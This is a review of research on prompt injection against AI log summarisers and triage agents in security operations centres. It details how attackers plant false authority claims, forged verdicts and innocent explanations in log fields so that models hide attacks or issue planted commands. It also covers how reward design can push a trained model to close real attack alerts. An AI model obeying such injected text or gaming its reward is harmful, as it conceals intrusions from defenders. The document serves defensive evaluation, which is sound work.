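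Shah concludes that noticing an injection and resisting it are separate abilities. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the injected text in 115 of 160 runs but issued a dangerous command of its own in 31. It issued none in 50 runs on harmless logs, so the injected text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the text in 128 runs and issued a dangerous command in 25 (15.6%). That rate doesn't show influence, because Opus also issued dangerous commands in 18% of runs on harmless logs, but it issued the specific planted command in 8.8% of the attack runs, which is better evidence.

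Even Sonnet's figures do not show that it noticed an injection and was influenced by it in the same run. Its 115 and 31 runs add up to fewer than 160, so they might not have overlapped. The clearest case of both is a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro called an injected text suspicious, removed the address the data would have been sent to, and issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

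None of this measures concealment. The attacks in LogJack were meant to make agents run commands, and Shah scored whether the agents issued them, not what they wrote about the logs. In the condition closest to a summariser's job, Shah told the models to report their findings and fix nothing. Seven of the eight models then issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of runs, but Llama did so in 30%. A summariser with no tools would score zero on this measure, even if its report repeated a false cause or recommended the attacker's fix.

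The filter results apply more directly to summaries, because a filter scans the log before the model produces anything. But the LogJack texts contained commands, which filters are designed to detect. A text that only offers an innocent explanation might evade filters more easily.

Devstral 2 issued one planted command in all five runs, and its stated reason was that the logs documented the resolution. A summariser that trusts logs in the same way could treat as true a claim that the shop's security staff had approved the request. The Gemini run suggests a subtler failure, where a summary warns about an odd browser name but still repeats the explanation in that name. That is an inference from an agent's behaviour, and LogJack did not test it.

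### A false summary looks normal

The finished summary gives a filter even less to match. Google Cloud says that Model Armor also screens a model's output for things such as hate speech, personal data and malicious links, but the shop's false summary contains none of these. Shah found that checking the output caught some attacks in LogJack because dangerous commands have recognisable patterns. A statement that traffic was routine has no such pattern, and it is often true.

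Attackers have long tried to make their activity look normal. Besides signatures, defenders use *anomaly detection*, in which software learns what a system usually does and flags departures from it. One influential design recorded a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. It stored every sequence of six consecutive calls made during normal operation and later counted sequences that were not in the store, on the theory that a hijacked program would behave unusually.

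Wagner and Soto showed how an attacker could defeat such a detector with what they called a *mimicry attack*, which fits the harmful calls into a sequence that the detector accepts as normal, padding it where necessary with calls that have no effect. They converted an existing attack program into one that a real detector of this type did not notice. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues later applied a similar idea to network traffic in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*. Attackers could already evade signatures by making every copy of an attack look different, but the copies still looked abnormal. A blending attack also makes them resemble normal traffic.

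Imitating normal behaviour doesn't always fool a detector. *ProvAgent* (2026) notes that several detectors that track how programs and files interact are highly vulnerable to mimicry, but its own detector held up in a test on one dataset. That detector learns what behaviour is normal for each identity, so activity copied from elsewhere can look out of place. *IDSMorph* (2026) reports a loss of less than three percentage points when attackers copied both the content of normal traffic and the way legitimate users moved between services, though it cautions that other forms of imitation might work better. Both detectors benefit from differences the attacker failed to remove.

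A language model does the imitating for the attacker. Wagner and Soto's attacker had to study the detector and find a sequence it would accept. The shop's attacker supplies one false note, and the summariser turns it into a report with the same format and style as the many that correctly describe harmless traffic.

Wagner and Soto also mention that an attacker can escape detection more simply by making a program give wrong results without any unusual system calls. Their example is a hijacked web browser that leaves out every headline about one political party. They thought an intrusion detector could do little about this, but took some comfort that the damage to the rest of the system seemed limited. In a SOC, the damage could be greater because the omitted item may be an intrusion that nobody then investigates.

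Software can catch the omission only by comparing the summary with something outside it. If Elastic's rule raised an alert on the shop's request, a short program could check whether the summary mentioned it. But if the attacker had varied the SQL enough to evade the rule, there would be no alert to look for.

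## Laboratory tests of a single summariser or classifier

Three studies measured the threat directly by giving a single summariser or classifier log entries that contained injected text and scoring its output. Their headline attack success rates are 16.1%, 83.4% and, for one kind of injected text in one task, 96%. The studies used different models and, more importantly, counted different things as success, so the attack with the highest rate isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

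### One entry at a time

Pandey and Bhujang wrote a program that generated log entries from templates. The malicious entries represented SQL injection, command injection, scanning, requests for files outside a website's folder (path traversal), bulk logins with stolen passwords (credential stuffing) and data smuggled out in domain-name lookups (DNS tunnelling). The field names and attack types followed two public research datasets, but no entry came from a real network. Each condition had 200 entries, 80 harmless and 120 malicious. The program added injected text to one randomly chosen attacker-written field in each malicious entry and left the harmless entries unchanged.

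OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then processed each entry separately, performing one of three tasks: labelling the entry, summarising it or recommending a response. The researchers combined these tasks with four prompt designs and four kinds of injected text, giving 48 conditions. The injected texts were plain orders, claims of authority, forged endings and verdicts, and plain orders with a prefix that made them look like encoded data. The table gives the results for the simplest prompt, which had no defences.

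| Injected text | Classifier labelled the attack benign | Summary served the attacker | Model advised no action or argued against escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Claimed authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged ending or verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is a share of 120 entries, so 68% means that gpt-4o-mini labelled 82 attacks benign. The margin of error on the main results is 7 to 9 percentage points. The difference between 34% and 39% could easily be chance, but the gaps between 17% and 68% and between 49% and 96% are too large for that. Across all three tasks and four kinds of text, the average success rate was 26.6%, and the strongest defence reduced it to 11.8%.

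The classifier result measures concealment directly, because the entries record attacks but are labelled benign. In a SOC that closed alerts based on the label, no analyst would see those 82 entries. Partial downgrades stayed below 8% in every classification condition, so the label usually either held or flipped completely.

Summaries were easier to manipulate than labels overall, but not with every kind of text. Averaged over the four kinds, manipulation worked on undefended summaries 38% of the time and on undefended labels 21%, but forged endings and verdicts account for the whole difference. Claims of authority worked better on the classifier than on the summariser. In the shop's case, where the attacker poses as the security staff, a gpt-4o-mini classifier would probably have been more vulnerable than a summariser.

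Because a summary has no label to count, the researchers scored it as a success for the attacker if it accepted the injected instruction, left out the attack or ended with a benign judgement that the log entry contradicted. Forged endings and verdicts succeeded 96% of the time by this measure, although 0% of those summaries had an explicit benign label.

The 0% apparently leaves out the paper's own printed example, which calls an SQL injection benign, because even one benign label among 120 summaries would have rounded to 1%. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers decided that a summary had omitted or softened an attack. Most of the summaries probably did mislead, because the effect is so large. But the paper doesn't show how many of the 96% left out the SQL (or its equivalent) completely and how many mentioned it in milder words. An analyst has a much better chance of noticing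 the attack if the summary mentions it at all.

Each summary also described a single entry, whereas a SOC's summariser covers a batch. With one entry in the prompt, the injected text makes up a large share of what the model reads, and the model has no ordinary traffic to describe instead. A batch might dilute the injected text, but it might also make a forged ending more damaging if the model then ignored the entries after it. The experiment can't show whether either would happen.

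### Whether the injected text was responsible

Some of these attacks might have gone unreported even without injected text, and only a run on clean entries can show how many. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in long inputs, includes a clean run, in which a model met the attacker's goal 3% of the time on a paper-reviewing task. Pandey and Bhujang had no clean run, so they could not calculate a baseline miss rate.

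The order disguised as encoded data partly substitutes for a measurement of how often the model overlooks attacks by itself. It had a 0% success rate in all 12 conditions where the researchers used it, across every task and prompt design. Any summary that left out the attack counted as a success, so a model that often overlooked attacks by itself would have produced at least a few. With no successes in 120 entries, the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 2.5%.

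But that text wasn't neutral, because it still contained an obvious order to ignore earlier instructions. That order may have made the model more likely to report the entry than an ordinary browser name would have. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports this effect in Google's Gemini 4, which changed its verdict on some cases to malicious when their log entries contained planted orders. The real baseline miss rate of gpt-4o-mini could therefore be somewhat above zero. It would have to be very high to explain the 68% or the 96%, and the attacks were easy to recognise because the program wrote them from standard templates. A much lower baseline miss rate could explain the 7% and 9% for plain orders, so those results are less secure.

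The researchers included 80 harmless entries in each condition to catch any prompt design that made the model label everything malicious, but the paper gives no results for them. If gpt-4o-mini also flagged most of the harmless entries, its perfect score against the disguised orders would be little evidence that it can recognise attacks.

### A simulator built from older results

Pandey and Bhujang also built a "mock analyst", a program that imitates a language model. For each entry it decides whether the injection succeeds, using probabilities from earlier papers on prompt injection. Other developers can test their software cheaply because the program doesn't call a real model, and they can repeat the result exactly because the same entry always gets the same decision.

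The mock analyst predicted the real model's behaviour poorly. It predicted that plain orders would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended classifier, but they hid none. Its prediction for forged endings and verdicts in undefended summaries was close, at 95% against 96% for gpt-4o-mini, but it underestimated how well the same forgeries would work against defences. Over all 48 conditions, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The average error was 22 to 30 percentage points.

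Most of the earlier papers described models that still obeyed plain instructions. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that simulations can suggest hypotheses but can't show that a model is robust. Their own results, which they call a snapshot, have a similar limit. gpt-4o-mini came out in 2024, and a SOC that assumed a 68% or 96% failure rate for its current model could be as wrong as the simulator was, with an estimate that is too high or too low.

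### A rate that pools four aims

LogInject, which Karanjai and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2026, is a much larger benchmark. It has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 (20%) contain injected text. Without added defences, three production language models did what the attacker intended in 83.4% of cases on average, and the most vulnerable did so in 88.2%.

Those figures combine concealment with three other aims, and the abstract gives no separate rate for concealment. If each aim had an equal share of the entries, the success rate for concealment could be anywhere from 34% to 100%, with the lowest figure requiring that the other three aims never failed. The abstract also doesn't identify the three models, define success for each aim, or report how often the models misread entries with no injected text.

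LogInject's 83.4% and Pandey and Bhujang's average of 26.6% may not conflict. Two of Pandey and Bhujang's four kinds of text hardly ever worked, which pulls their average down, and their best results in each task (68%, 96% and 39%) fall on both sides of the LogInject figure. Some of the LogInject aims may also be easier to achieve. A security model is instructed to look for threats, so text that raises a false alarm fits its instructions better than text that hides an attack. LogInject also shows that the vulnerability is not limited to gpt-4o-mini, since injected text in log fields often influences several models that companies use.

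### When a search selects the entries

The Emerging Evaluations Project tested a summariser that received log entries through retrieval-augmented generation. The project ran five small open models on local hardware: Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3 Mini. The prompt asked for a green or red status, followed by one paragraph on any directory traversal or login anomalies in the previous 24 hours. The injected text, placed in the browser name of a web request, told the model to direct the reader to an outside email address.

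The log held 10, 50 or 100 entries. The project planted one injected entry, several, or one worded to resemble the events in the analyst's question. This gave nine conditions, and each model ran 50 times in each, for a total of 2,250 runs. The attack succeeded in 362 runs (16.1%).

| Entries in the log | One injected entry | Several injected entries | One injected entry worded like a security event |
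|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

Four-fifths of the successes came from two conditions, both with ten log entries. The overall rate of 16.1% therefore depends mostly on which conditions the project tested. If it had tested only logs of 50 and 100 entries, the rate would have been about 2.5%.

In two conditions the search never selected the injected entry, so the zero success rates there don't show whether the models would have resisted it. Excluding those conditions raises the overall success rate to 20.7%. The researchers redesigned an earlier version of the experiment because it didn't record what the search returned, so they couldn't tell whether a model had resisted the injected text or never seen it. The same question applies to any test of a retrieval system that reports a low attack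 success rate.

The search results follow no clear trend with log size. The search found the single injected entry among 50 entries but not among 100, and the disguised one among 100 but not among 50. Every retrieval rate the project discusses is either 0% or 100%, presumably because the same question about the same stored entries returns the same excerpts each time. If so, the 250 runs in a condition repeat one search 250 times. They provide good evidence of how the models react to one set of excerpts, but very little evidence of how often a search would retrieve an attacker's entry from another log.

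With 50 entries and a single injected one, retrieval passed the injected text to the models in every run, but the attack never succeeded. The project suggests that the injected entry stands out more in a small batch because it has less competition. It warns that SOCs often create small batches when they rotate logs, have quiet nights or narrow an investigation to a few suspicious events. A triage model that receives only the shop's alert has the smallest possible batch. Pandey and Bhujang gave gpt-4o-mini one entry at a time, which might partly explain their high rates.

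In the ten-entry log, planting several copies lowered the success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%. The project's guess is that the models treated the repetition as noise. In the 50-entry log, however, planting several copies was the only method that worked, and it worked mostly against Mistral, which passed on the address in 44% of runs.

The models also differed a lot. With ten entries and one injected entry, Qwen passed on the address in every run and Mistral in 90%. Averaged over all nine conditions, the rates were 26.4% for Qwen, 26.0% for Mistral, 13.8% for Llama, 11.8% for Gemma and 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini. The project advises against choosing Phi-3 because of its low rate, since a model may resist injected text because it follows all instructions badly, including the analyst's. In Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, a security researcher's account of similar tests in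 April 2026, one model resisted all eight injected texts but had also returned broken output for every ordinary attack.

### What each study counted as success

The Emerging Evaluations Project counted a run as a breach when the summary passed on the planted address. Its 60.4% breach rate therefore measures misdirected action, not concealment. An analyst who read the Mistral summary that the project published would still know that something had happened.

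Some runs counted as failed attacks may have concealed something. A summary that gave the status as green, left out the directory traversal and never mentioned the address would count as a failed attack. The project made every model state green or red, so its stored outputs could show how often models gave a green status to a log containing an attack, but its report doesn't include that figure.

| Study | Models | What the model read | What counted as success | Was it concealment? |
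|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang, labels | gpt-4o-mini | One generated entry | A benign label on an attack | Yes |
| Pandey and Bhujang, summaries | gpt-4o-mini | One generated entry | Accepting the text, omitting the attack or a false benign judgement | Mostly |
| Karanjai and colleagues | Three production models | Entries from a 12,847-entry benchmark | Any of four aims | Only one of the four |
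| Emerging Evaluations Project | Five small open models | Excerpts from 10 to 100 entries | Passing on a planted address | No |
| *LogJack* | Eight models with tools | Cloud logs | Issuing a planted command | No |

The easiest criteria to score are the least related to concealment. A short program can search the output for an email address or a command, or compare a label with the right answer. But someone has to know what a summary should have contained and judge its tone to tell whether it played down an attack, which may be why few researchers measure this.

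Scoring an output only by whether it contains the planted text can also mislead. Manivannan and Alharthi propose tests for their own system that would separately record whether the planted text appears word for word in the report, whether the model acts on it, and whether it triggers an unintended tool call. They want the text to appear, because leaving it out would suppress evidence. A good summary of the Emerging Evaluations Project's log would warn that somebody had tried to plant a contact address and might quote it, but a rule that searched only for the address would count that summary as a breach. The project says it applied fixed grading rules but doesn't spell them out. The two outputs it prints both pass on the address as real advice, so they are breaches by any standard.

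No model would invent that particular address from a clean log, so a run without injected text would almost certainly score zero, and leaving it out matters little. A concealment rate measured without a clean run, however, can only be an upper estimate of the injected text's effect.

Labels and summaries can also contradict each other. In the Wolf Solutions tests, sylink 32B received a web request that contained Shellshock, a well-known attack on a program that runs commands, along with a note asking the reader to disregard the entry. The model named the exploit and described the attempt to steal a password file, but rated the event "info", the lowest level, with 95% confidence. That result would count as concealment in a suppression rate, but an analyst who read the summary would find the attack. Pandey and Bhujang's forged endings had the opposite effect, producing misleading summaries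 without a benign label. A SOC that reads only the label or only the summary needs to know how often attacks corrupt that output.

The logs are another reason for caution. Pandey and Bhujang point out that real logs contain truncated fields, parsing errors and vendor-specific formats, which could help or hinder an attacker. Truncation would often hinder the attacker, because the researchers' program put the injected text at the end of a field and many systems cut fields short. The mix of entries was also unrealistic, since 60% were attacks, whereas most alerts in a real SOC are false alarms. A developer who tells the model to expect false alarms makes an innocent explanation more believable.

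### Newer models

Most of the models these studies name date from 2023 and 2024. A SOC might still run them, because small models are cheap enough for large volumes of logs and can run on an organisation's own machines. But they are probably easier targets than the average current model. In *INFUSE* (2026), a general benchmark of indirect prompt injection against agents, 33.8% of attacks on gpt-4o-mini succeeded, compared with an average of 19.6% across all the models covered. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a higher rate, at 41.9%.

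A newer or larger model isn't always safer. In the same benchmark, the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5. Wolf Solutions argues that the ability that makes a model good at following instructions also makes it vulnerable to injected text, so better models are easier to fool.

The Wolf Solutions results only partly support this. The researcher gave models 18 log events one at a time, eight of them with injected text, and asked for a severity, a confidence score and a short summary. A version of Cisco's security model trained to follow instructions rated all eight as "info", while the version without that training often produced unusable output. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 flagged two injected texts that the 26-billion version missed. But Qwen 3.5 9B, a capable model and one of the newest tested,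 flagged four of the eight, more than any other model, and described them as attempts to manipulate an AI.

Every model that gave usable verdicts accepted a false message from an administrator about an authorised penetration test. This agrees with the 68% that Pandey and Bhujang reported for claimed authority, and extends it to a wider range of models. Qwen 3.5 seemed to treat browser names and other fields that outsiders usually write as suspicious, but to accept messages that appeared to come from the system itself.

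The test used only eight entries, and few of them contained an attack apart from the injected text. A model that rated a harmless password change as routine because of a note was not hiding an attack. Some models also rated real attacks as "info" when there was no injected text, and the smaller version of Gemma gave three different verdicts on three identical login attempts. The test is good evidence that a false claim of authority can mislead current open models, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

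Canale's November 2026 tests are the most careful on recent models. Canale simulated a large company's logs and asked Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 to triage alerts, giving them up to 25 of the underlying events and some background on the people and machines involved. The system prompt told the models to treat every field as untrusted data. A confident "benign" verdict closed the alert, so the tests examined whether an attack could be concealed.

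Canale tested five fixed texts, including plain orders, a fake tool call and a request to disable alerting. Each simulated attack was run with and without the text, a comparison missing from the other log studies. When every field that the attacker could write contained injected text, flash-lite closed one case that it kept open without the text, and kept open three that it closed without it. Gemini 4 closed none. About 10% of verdicts changed between paired runs anyway, so the single closure could be noise. None of the five texts claimed authority, so the experiment doesn't show that authority claims, Pandey and Bhujang's strongest text against classifiers, have stopped working.

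In another experiment, a second copy of flash-lite acted as an adaptive attacker. It wrote text for the attacker's fields, received only the resulting verdict, and tried again. Canale started with 46 attacks. Flash-lite had already closed 19 of them with no injected text, and the attacker got 22% of the other 27 closed at the first attempt, 37% within four attempts and 56% within eight. Canale had the budget to test 28 attacks on Gemini 4. The model closed four of them with no injected text, and the attacker got four of the remaining 24 closed, all at the first attempt.

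The texts that worked gave innocent explanations for the activity, and the warning about untrusted data did not stop them. They described it as a health check, routine maintenance or debugging that a named team had approved, sometimes with a ticket number. *ALIBI* (2026) describes the same approach against language models that analyse suspected malware. Text in the file presents the program as a legitimate security tool and gives harmless reasons for its suspicious features. The model follows its system prompt and reasons in an orderly way but still reaches the wrong answer.

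It is less certain how much of the 56% is due to persuasion. Canale describes no run in which the attacker added meaningless text, and if small changes in a log can flip a verdict, eight attempts give a borderline case eight chances to flip. A real attacker would also struggle to use eight attempts, because outsiders seldom learn how a SOC's model has classified them. Most of the attempts also led the models to call the case malicious (85% for flash-lite and 81% for Gemini 4). The first-attempt rates, 22% and 17%, better indicate what an outsider could achieve, though Gemini 4's rate rests on four attacks.

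An attacker who gets no feedback might prepare texts against a different model. Canale took the explanations that the attacker had written for the two Gemini models and replayed them on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Canale had trained on labelled alerts. Qwen3-4B closed 28% of the attacks both without injected text and with the fixed texts, but between 36% and 40% with the replayed explanations.

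## Tests of whole triage pipelines, and what they miss without manipulation

Qwen3-4B would have closed most of the attacks it missed in Canale's replay test even if no text had been injected. Anyone who saw only the runs with injected text might attribute every closure to that text.

A missed attack is evidence of manipulation only if the model would otherwise have reported it. A tester can check this by running the same attack twice, once with ordinary text in the attacker-written fields and once with injected text. Each pair of runs has one of four results.

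| | Reported with injected text | Missed with injected text |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported without it** | No effect | Added miss |
| **Missed without it** | Backfire | Baseline miss |

The bottom row gives the baseline miss rate, and injected text is responsible only for the misses added to it. Injected text sometimes backfires by drawing attention to an attack that the model would otherwise have dismissed, so a SOC can calculate the net increase in misses by subtracting the backfires from the added misses.

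Several studies from 2026 tested triage without anyone trying to mislead the model, so they measure baseline miss rates. These rates range from zero to more than 90% and seem to depend largely on the model and on whether it receives the evidence or has to search for it.

### When the evidence is in front of the model

Models rarely miss a web attack when given the request directly. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 249 web requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max and asked whether each was an exploitable attack. Of these, 117 were attacks that worked on deliberately insecure practice websites, 57 looked like attacks but did no harm there, and 75 were ordinary. The models caught 94.9% to 98.3% of the working attacks, and ModSecurity, a signature-based firewall, caught 96.6%. The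 models wrongly flagged 28–40% of the ordinary requests, compared with the firewall's 20%.

Eight attacks were each missed by at least one of the four models. The researchers gave those eight to all four models again, this time asking for the type of attack, its purpose, any disguise and its severity. For four of the eight, every model named the type correctly and explained the purpose well. By the paper's rules, not understanding the attack explained only 12.5% to 50% of the misses, depending on the model.

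Each of those percentages is a share of the same eight attacks, including ones that the model had caught the first time. GLM 5.2, which has the 50% figure, had missed only two of 117 attacks. The scoring rules were also lenient. When asked again, all four models called two path traversal attempts harmless, yet the paper counts three of the eight answers as understood because their explanations scored well enough. Counting them as failures would change the range to 25–50%.

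A model can explain an attack correctly and still decide that it doesn't matter. Given the shop's log entry with an ordinary browser name, it might recognise the SQL, judge that the query could not have run, and recommend no action. An analyst reading that recommendation could not tell whether a prompt injection had caused it.

Other tests that give the model the evidence also report low miss rates. In *SIABench*, the benchmark from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a model triages an alert using a selected recording of network traffic. On one set of 100 alerts, 50 of them attacks, GPT-5 caught 48 attacks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all 50. On a smaller set, Claude caught four of five. For comparison, *SIR-Bench* (2026) puts the detection rate of tier-2 analysts, who investigate the alerts that first-line staff pass on, at about 85–90%, though on different alerts.

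Some models err mainly by raising false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on Windows and Linux system logs from 51 scenarios. The models did well at detecting data theft, but on other tasks they often reported harmless activity as an attack, apparently because they treated unusual names and large volumes of activity as suspicious. Such a model may have a low baseline miss rate and still be of little use in a SOC, because staff would have to check all its false alarms.

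### When the model has to find the evidence

An alert seldom contains everything an analyst needs to judge it. Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, in which the model has to search for the missing information. They took logs recorded on a network during a four-day attack and replayed them through a working SIEM, which raised alerts as it would in a SOC. An agent received one alert at a time, could search the SIEM for related alerts, addresses and user names, and then had to dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 came from the attack.

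The researchers ran GPT-4.1 on every alert in five ways. In the simplest, the model did up to three searches before deciding. In the other four, it searched step by step, took the majority verdict of three separate investigations, reviewed its own decision, or wrote and answered questions to check its decision.

The simplest approach did best, but it still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). The approach that used checking questions did worst, dismissing 158 (70.2%) while processing more than six times as much text. Its checking stage corrected 25 decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong, mostly by dismissing alerts that had been correctly escalated. The self-review approach corrected 16 decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong, usually without retrieving any new record, and it mainly created false alarms.

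Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 wrongly dismissed attack alerts came from investigations that had retrieved no records. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did.

Empty searches gave the agents almost no evidence about whether an alert was harmless. A search can come back empty because the agent picked the wrong time window, or searched for a web address that the attacker requested only once. Investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones, so these dismissals were right 82% of the time. An agent that dismissed alerts at random would have been right equally often, because 82% of all the alerts in the test were harmless.

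These figures are correlations, and an attack that leaves few traces might cause both an empty search and a wrong decision, but the evidence mostly points to poor searching. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one approach, so the SIEM usually held enough to justify an escalation. On the 120 attack alerts where both the simplest agent and the step-by-step agent found records, the simplest agent escalated 85 and the step-by-step agent 79. The step-by-step agent did worse overall largely because its searches more often found nothing.

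A dismissed alert is also less serious than an undetected attack. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans for hidden pages and weak plug-ins, in which the attacker sent many similar requests. An agent that dismissed 91 alerts still escalated the other 134, and an analyst might need only one of them to notice the attack. The attacker's attempts to gain higher privileges matter more, but they produced only two alerts, too few to estimate a miss rate.

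### Demanding more evidence before closing an alert

The researchers found that the agents did not search harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, and four of the five approaches retrieved fewer records before a dismissal. A wrong dismissal is the more serious error because it ends the investigation, while a wrong escalation only wastes an analyst's time. Tsegai and colleagues designed a framework called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct this imbalance in how the agents search.

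AIDA divides the work among four components. The Strategist, a language model, chooses up to five searches per round. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs them and records the results in a log that nothing can overwrite, listing failed searches separately from those that found nothing. The Strategist must then commit to a verdict and cite the records that support it. The Adversary, a model that sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge, also a model, then decides the case or orders another round, up to a limit of three.

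The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the case. It counts an empty search as a gap in the evidence.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five simpler approaches, but most of the additional escalations were real attacks. Only 12 of its 230 escalations were false alarms. It made more than twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11, so a SOC with 5,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $550 daily.

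The debate between the components explains less of this improvement than the design suggests. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them decisions to escalate harmless alerts. It never overturned a decision to dismiss a real attack, and no case went to another round. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same as the full framework, while using less than a fifth of the text. The Adversary and Judge mainly removed false alarms. The fall in missed attacks therefore seems to come from how the Strategist searches and treats empty results.

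AIDA's results also depend on the model that runs it. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, AIDA matched its results with GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught only 9.3% of the attacks. In a second attack recording with 337 alerts, AIDA with GPT-4.1 caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts. All the recordings come from one family of datasets, and the researchers tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the first attack.

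Nobody has tested AIDA against injected text. Its rule for dismissals protects better against missing evidence than against false evidence. The rule might help an attacker, because a false note describing the shop's request as an approved test looks like positive evidence that the activity was harmless. The Adversary would catch the lie only if the SIEM held something that contradicted it, such as a list of the shop's scanning machines.

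### What triage removes from the analysts' queue

Canale counted whole attacks as well as alerts, and followed them through every stage of a detection system. The logs came from a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. At its normal size, the company has 200 employees, 23 services and 35 log sources, which record about 415,000 events a day. The simulator adds 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an emergency.

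The first stage uses detectors, including signatures and programs that learn what is normal for each person or machine. Detectors raise too many alarms to use alone. Signatures found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. The second stage, called fusion, combines weak signals about the same person, machine or program into one risk score between 0 and 1, giving less weight to rules that fire often. In the third stage, a language model reads each alert with some of the events behind it and decides whether to close the alert.

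The table follows 73 attacks from one simulated run of two days.

| Stage | Attacks still visible to analysts | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the logs | 73 | – |
| After detection and fusion | 39 | 32.7 |
| After triage by flash-lite | 22 | 2.7 |
| After triage by Gemini 4 | 27 | 3.3 |
| After triage by Gemini 4 as an agent that can search | 30 | 9.3 |

Of the 73 attacks, 34 escaped detection before any language model saw them. The models then removed about 90% of the false alarms, which is why a SOC uses them, but flash-lite also removed 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 removed 12 (31%). Canale counts an attack as lost only when the model has closed every alert about it.

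The run is not a perfectly clean baseline, because Canale had placed instruction-like text in a tenth of the fields that outsiders could write to. In separate paired tests, such text almost never caused a closure, so most or all of the losses would probably have happened without it.

The miss rate is much higher than in the tests with web requests, partly because many of the simulated attacks use valid accounts and legitimate tools, so no single event looks like an attack. The model's instructions also warn that harmless activity often looks suspicious, which encourages it to close alerts. Without background details such as a person's role, usual hours and on-call status, flash-lite kept 21% of the 73 attacks instead of 30%, with no fewer false alarms.

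Training can make the problem worse. Canale trained Qwen3-4B on labelled alerts, leaving out ten of the attack types, then tested it on 83 alerts from four of those types. The model closed 36% of them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised this to between 43% and 86% over six training runs. The rewards may be one reason. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and closing an attack lost 1, while sending an attack for human review earned half a point and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, and review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore earns more whenever *p* is below 0.4, so a model could maximize its reward by closing an alert it considered 35% likely to be an attack.

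Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 gave mixed results. An extra round of ordinary training on labelled examples worked better, cutting the share of closed attacks to 13%.

### Limiting what the model may close

Canale then added a fixed rule, or "harness", that let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the risk score was below 0.9. With this rule, flash-lite missed 11 of the 39 attacks instead of 17, but there were 4.6 more false alarms a day.

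A redesigned pipeline has a fusion stage that passes some of the risk along the links between people, machines and programs, so one attack tends to raise several alerts. Rare and severe signals and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model decides only the remaining alerts, under the same confidence rule.

Over three simulated runs with 209 attacks, this pipeline detected 127. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's decisions, and it lost none of them. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three further runs, generated after Canale had fixed the design, Gemini 4 lost four attacks.

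Most of the remaining misses occur before the model sees anything. In the first three runs, 82 of the 209 attacks never produced an alert. The pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types. If an attack of another type is missing from a summary, the cause is much more likely to be the detectors than the model or any text the attacker wrote.

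The simulation probably makes the pipeline look better in other ways too. It logs every layer of the company's systems and usually keeps complete records of who owns which machine. It also contains around 49 attacks a day among 200 employees, far more than a real company would see. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's pipelines found the intruders only once without exceeding 100 false alarms a day.

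### Misses that the scoring program creates

Some apparent misses come from the software that reads the model's answers. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) tested a small model they had trained to label log entries by attack type. A scoring program searched each answer for a field name containing an underscore, but the model wrote the name with a space. The program discarded every answer without an error message and reported 0% accuracy. A program that accepted both spellings scored the same answers at 76%.

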